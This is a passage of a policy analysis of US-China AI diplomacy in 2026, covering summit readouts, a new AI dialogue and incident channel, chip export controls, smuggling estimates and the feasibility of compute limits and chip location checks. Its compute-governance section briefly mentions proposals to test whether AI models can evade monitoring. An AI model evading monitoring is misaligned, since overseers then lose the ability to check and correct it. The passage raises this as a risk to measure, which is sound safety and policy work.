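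Xi met Trump at the White House four days later. According to the Chinese readout quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that on AI the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". In the published accounts of the 2026 summits, this is the closest he came to mentioning the chip controls. The remark could refer to them, since withholding chips is a way to guard against China, but it would equally fit American accusations that Chinese companies copy American models by training their own on those models' answers. Xi named no policy and set no condition, and he went on to propose continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

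The accounts of Trump's position on AI are hard to reconcile. According to the Chinese readout, he told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more. Hours before the meeting, he had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The White House had not published a readout by the next morning, so the detailed account of what Trump told Xi about AI came from Beijing.

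The governments then announced two results, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Washington calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's announcement calls it an "AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese text. "Next" implies that the governments already counted an earlier conversation, presumably the one in New York, as part of the dialogue.

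A channel for incidents could be useful if, for example, an AI system in one country attacked networks in the other and the victim had to work out quickly whether a government had ordered the attack. In announcing the channel, neither side defined an incident or said which offices would be in contact.

Those sentences do not mention chips, which were left to the trade negotiation. Bessent had secured a two-month extension of the truce there, to 10 January 2027. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), the short extension seemed to push technology restrictions, tariffs and rare earths into the next round.

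### Shenzhen, November 2026

Washington issued the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's ministries had just condemned the rule and threatened to respond. The timing made this summit a better test than any earlier one of whether Beijing would suspend its cooperation on AI in protest.

Xi broke with nearly five decades of practice by meeting Trump at the airport. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese readout, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. Xi said they should manage "constructively" any disagreements they could not resolve at once. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump as the meeting began.

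Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained open. It is not known whether Xi brought up the rule in private, but he did not let it stop the AI talks, at least in public.

It is unclear exactly what the leaders agreed. Trump said that they saw a need for "joint guardrails" and gave no details, while China's account repeated that AI must stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement released after the talks that included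 this agreement. Until Beijing confirms it, the claim rests on one American official's account. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November or whether the summit took its place.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They confirmed in September that they would meet twice more in 2026, at summits in China and the United States, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The truce runs out on 10 January, weeks after the Miami summit. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing needs to "negotiate night and day" before the summit to stop further export controls, according to China Money Network.

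### Why Beijing has kept chips out of the AI talks

One explanation is that Beijing now treats AI safety separately from chip exports. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, recommended this in May, telling AFP that leaving chip exports to other meetings "may help create a better atmosphere". His colleague Xiao Qian made a similar case for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Neither speaks for the government. If Beijing has taken this approach, the AI talks will probably continue whatever Washington does about chips, and Chinese officials will probably raise their complaints elsewhere.

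Shenzhen fits the pattern of keeping chip controls separate from AI talks well, but Geneva does not, because Chinese diplomats protested the controls in the AI meeting itself. Beijing therefore seems to have adopted this separation later, perhaps only in 2026. Lima is an intermediate case, since Xi raised both subjects at one meeting but did not link them.

China may also want relief less than it used to. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that the controls help Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips, so officials will tolerate the existing ones unless Washington escalates dramatically. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) similarly attributes the silence in May partly to "reduced urgency". If so, China would be expected to say little about the existing controls in any forum, including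 trade talks, and to turn down chips that Washington offers, as it did with the H200.

The campaign against the MATCH Act and the threats in November both concerned new restrictions, which Trivium had excepted, so neither is a counterexample. The truce of October 2025 follows the same pattern, since Washington suspended its newest blacklist rule and kept the older chip rules. The weakness of this explanation is that it treats Beijing as having a single view. Lee describes a contest between security officials who distrust American chips and others who want the AI industry to grow faster, and a worse shortage of compute could strengthen those who want faster growth.

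China may instead be saving the complaint for trade bargaining. If so, the complaint should surface near deadlines, through the commerce ministry, together with something Washington needs. The ministry's threat in November fits this pattern well. It came less than eight weeks before the truce was due to expire, and China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was also due to run out that month. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes the bargain at stake as an October 2025 pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation.

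This account is the hardest to test, because a government holding a complaint in reserve will voice it only some of the time. The account would look wrong if China renewed the truce in January without asking for any concession on the remote-access rule.

The most likely answer combines these explanations. Beijing has kept chips out of the AI talks since May 2026, as far as the public record shows. It can do so partly because it no longer wants everything that Washington is willing to sell, and partly because it can fight new restrictions in the trade talks. The coming weeks could show which motive matters most. If Beijing really treats AI safety as a separate issue, the dialogue and the incident channel should survive even if the trade talks fail. If it mainly wants time to build its own industry, it should be willing to settle for a promise of no further controls. If it offers minerals in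 exchange for a weaker remote-access rule, that would suggest its main motive is bargaining.

The two countries have so far agreed on a statement of principle, a dialogue and a communication channel. These require almost no concessions from Beijing, and none of them depends on who has the better chips. An agreement to limit the computing power used for AI would be different, because China would be accepting a ceiling on a resource that it says the United States is unfairly withholding.

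## The dispute over limiting AI through computing power

A limit on computing power appeals to people who want to govern AI because chips are much easier to track than software. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a finished model across a border in hours, but a large training cluster fills whole buildings and uses chips from a handful of manufacturers with sales records. Ownership is also concentrated, with the research organisation Epoch AI estimating that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

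Compute governance means overseeing or limiting AI development through these chips and data centres. Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, includes rules that require developers to report training runs above a certain size, accept monitoring of them, or abandon them. He also includes controls that a country uses to slow its rivals.

The US export controls are unilateral and set no ceiling on computing power for American companies. Under an agreed limit, several governments would accept the same ceiling, and each would need ways to verify that the others were keeping to it. They could declare their data centres, let inspectors count the chips, and compare the totals with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI.

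### China's alternative

Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the Commerce Department released its tightened chip rules. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI. It holds that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI".

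The Initiative does not mention chips or computing power, but in it China does accept oversight. China calls for risk-based testing and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and it supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. A compute limit negotiated by several countries would therefore be compatible with the Initiative if it treated them equally. A cap on the size of any single training run might meet that condition. A freeze on each country's total stock of chips would be much harder to reconcile with equal rights, because it would make the American lead permanent.

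Xi later promoted a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. He first spoke about it at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025, where he said it could set governance rules and boost cooperation, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members that signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system.

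None of these offers of access to AI limits anyone's compute. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the organisation a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is gaining traction. Without American participation, the organisation could not verify a limit on the country that has most of the chips.

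Xi's July speech also hinted that Beijing might one day want limits for its own reasons. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in the same forum that this is his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She is not sure that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by it as safety researchers abroad.

### Slowing Chinese AI or replacing foreign chips

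American critics of the controls argue that they gave China's chipmakers the customers that Beijing had failed to find for them. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell write that China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014. Chinese companies still preferred better foreign products, and domestic chips met only about 30% of demand in 2025, against a target of 70%. The prospect of losing foreign supplies made buyers more willing to accept Chinese equipment. Chinese equipment makers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025.

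AI chips show a similar trend. Researchers at Fudan University put Chinese suppliers' share of shipments in China at just over 41% in 2025, and the market research firm TrendForce, which CSIS cites, projects 50% for 2026. But shipment share doesn't reflect how fast the chips are, and it can rise even if Chinese suppliers ship no more of them. If Chinese suppliers ship 40 chips and foreign suppliers 60, turning away 20 of the foreign chips raises the Chinese share from 40% to 50%. Beijing has been turning away Nvidia's H200s, which could account for part of the projected rise.

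Estimates of total compute make China look much less self-reliant. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that, since 2022, about 72% of AI chip computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI also counted chips by owner and found that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Neither method would count the chips ByteDance rents in Norway toward China's share.

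Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives a higher estimate, with China holding 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (quoted in Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). "Computing capacity" can include ordinary servers, so Wu may be measuring something broader than AI chips. Even by his figures, the United States has more than twice China's capacity.

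China also gets much of its computing power through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers are evading the controls, but China's reliance on them also shows that it has not yet replaced foreign chips.

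Huawei is far from matching Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies thinks China may need "a decade or so" to catch up in chips, according to DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). Cheap electricity partly compensates by letting China run larger numbers of less efficient chips, but it still has to make those chips.

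The controls therefore seem to have both sped up substitution and kept China short of compute. Which effect matters more depends on when the most important advances in AI will come. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* presents the controls as primarily about advanced AI, with semiconductors as a means to it. On that view, a strong Chinese chip industry in the mid-2030s could be worth accepting in return for a lead in the next few years. If the competition lasts for decades, the critics have the better case. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that restrictions may gain time but cannot replace investment in American research, education and talent.

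The American lead over China is smaller in models than in compute. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang wrote in November 2026 that American developers were six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's compute. The Fudan researchers cite a Stanford report in which the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7% in March on Arena, where users compare models' answers. Such votes may be a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, who supports the controls, called it the best model that anyone can download.

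Supporters of export controls say Chinese companies can stay close to US rivals with so few chips because the controls affect a whole ecosystem more than individual training runs, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues. A company can gather enough scarce chips to train one good model and still lack the compute to test many ideas or serve many customers. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

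Brookings attributes the compute shortage to limited capital as well as the export controls. It notes that Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Lifting the controls would narrow the gap in compute but probably would not close it.

### Whether compute still limits capability

Counting chips works as a safeguard only if dangerous systems need many of them. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that make this less certain. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records. Most would therefore have fallen below the threshold in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

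Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark results and model training data that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Such progress quickly undermines a fixed threshold. About 760 H100s, the number that triggers the November remote-access rule, would need over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. At Epoch AI's rate, two years of progress would let the same chips train an equally capable model in about three and a half months.

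Followers may gain efficiency even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and finds efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, one year of progress would cut the ten-year run to about two months.

A rule's effect also depends on which part of training it covers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's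 capability index. A cap on pretraining alone would have missed this improvement, and Kaplan warns that it could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, with risks of its own.

Anthropic would rather place independent evaluators inside AI companies to test what finished models can do, whether the models can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building their successors. These tests measure the danger more directly than a chip count does, but they would be much harder to include in a treaty between rivals. Inspectors can count chips without learning a company's methods, but they would need access to its most valuable secrets to test its best models.

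Kaplan's figures caused some alarm on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) raises the concern that they are "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, a secret project becomes easier. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had said "most" models, and that the strongest ones may have needed more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that a developer with this year's better methods would still need 10^26 to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but they illustrate that a threshold depends on the compute needed for the particular capabilities that governments fear.

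There is also a good argument that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With the same labour and a seventh of the compute, progress would be about 42% as fast. This only illustrates the formula, since China's research compute is not necessarily a seventh of America's. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a close link between growth in compute and growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Their model rules out the situation in which compute limits would be least reliable,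 where AI improves its own software fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips.

The evidence favours limiting the total compute available for research and large-scale use over setting a fixed threshold for single training runs. But a limit on total compute would restrict more ordinary business activity, and Beijing would find it harder to accept because China starts with much less compute than the US.

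### Leverage, trust and chip location

Supporters of the controls say that China negotiates because it is behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case in May 2026, saying that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University. Anthropic argued the same month for tightening controls on compute while democracies could still lock in their advantage. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a nine-to-one advantage in compute as a reason the United States has room to slow down. This is close to Dario Amodei's case for a lead, though Parrack lists the possible failure of the controls among the objections.

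A lead gives a country leverage in a negotiation only if it is willing to trade some of that lead away. So far Washington has not offered the chipmaking machines that Beijing wants most. If American policy is to lock in the lead, China has little reason to accept a limit on computing power that would help preserve it.

The Fudan researchers, Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, call chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. They object that H200 sellers must send the chips through the United States for testing, as well as pay Washington its share of the revenue. They say the testing creates a risk of tampering and would require China to recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain. The objection to testing is reasonable, since few governments would build critical systems on hardware that a rival had handled. The sincerity test is less convincing, because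 Beijing told companies to avoid American chips before these terms existed and agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons without any relief from the controls.

The US and Chinese governments disagree over chip tracking, which one can see as a safeguard and the other as a threat. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a means of verifying their location. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea.

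In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge is sent must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai, nearly 4,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The check does not require the ability to read the chip's data or switch it off.

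When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, eight days after the Action Plan came out, it grouped location tracking with remote shutdown as alleged security risks. Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In December 2025 it presented optional software that let data-centre operators check the location of their own chips.

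Beijing had a commercial motive for steering buyers to Huawei, so the summons is weak evidence of how much Chinese officials feared a back door. It better illustrates what happens when one country introduces a verification tool to enforce its own controls. American supporters of location checks could reply that the checks might allow more sales, since Washington would have less reason to fear diversion. But the server would be under Washington's authority, and only foreign buyers would have to prove where their chips were.

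A reciprocal system would also have to cover American data centres, with software that both countries could inspect and keys that neither controlled alone. Neither government has publicly proposed such a system, so the Nvidia dispute does not show whether Beijing would accept one.

Any such system would also have to start from an agreed count of China's chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling differ by about 1.3 million H100s, enough for about fifty clusters of 25,000, each able to perform 10^26 operations in about four months. To close that gap, Beijing would have to declare chips whose buyers Washington wants to punish. Tracking built into Nvidia's chips would not cover Huawei's, and as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, American sales records will cover a smaller share of what they have.
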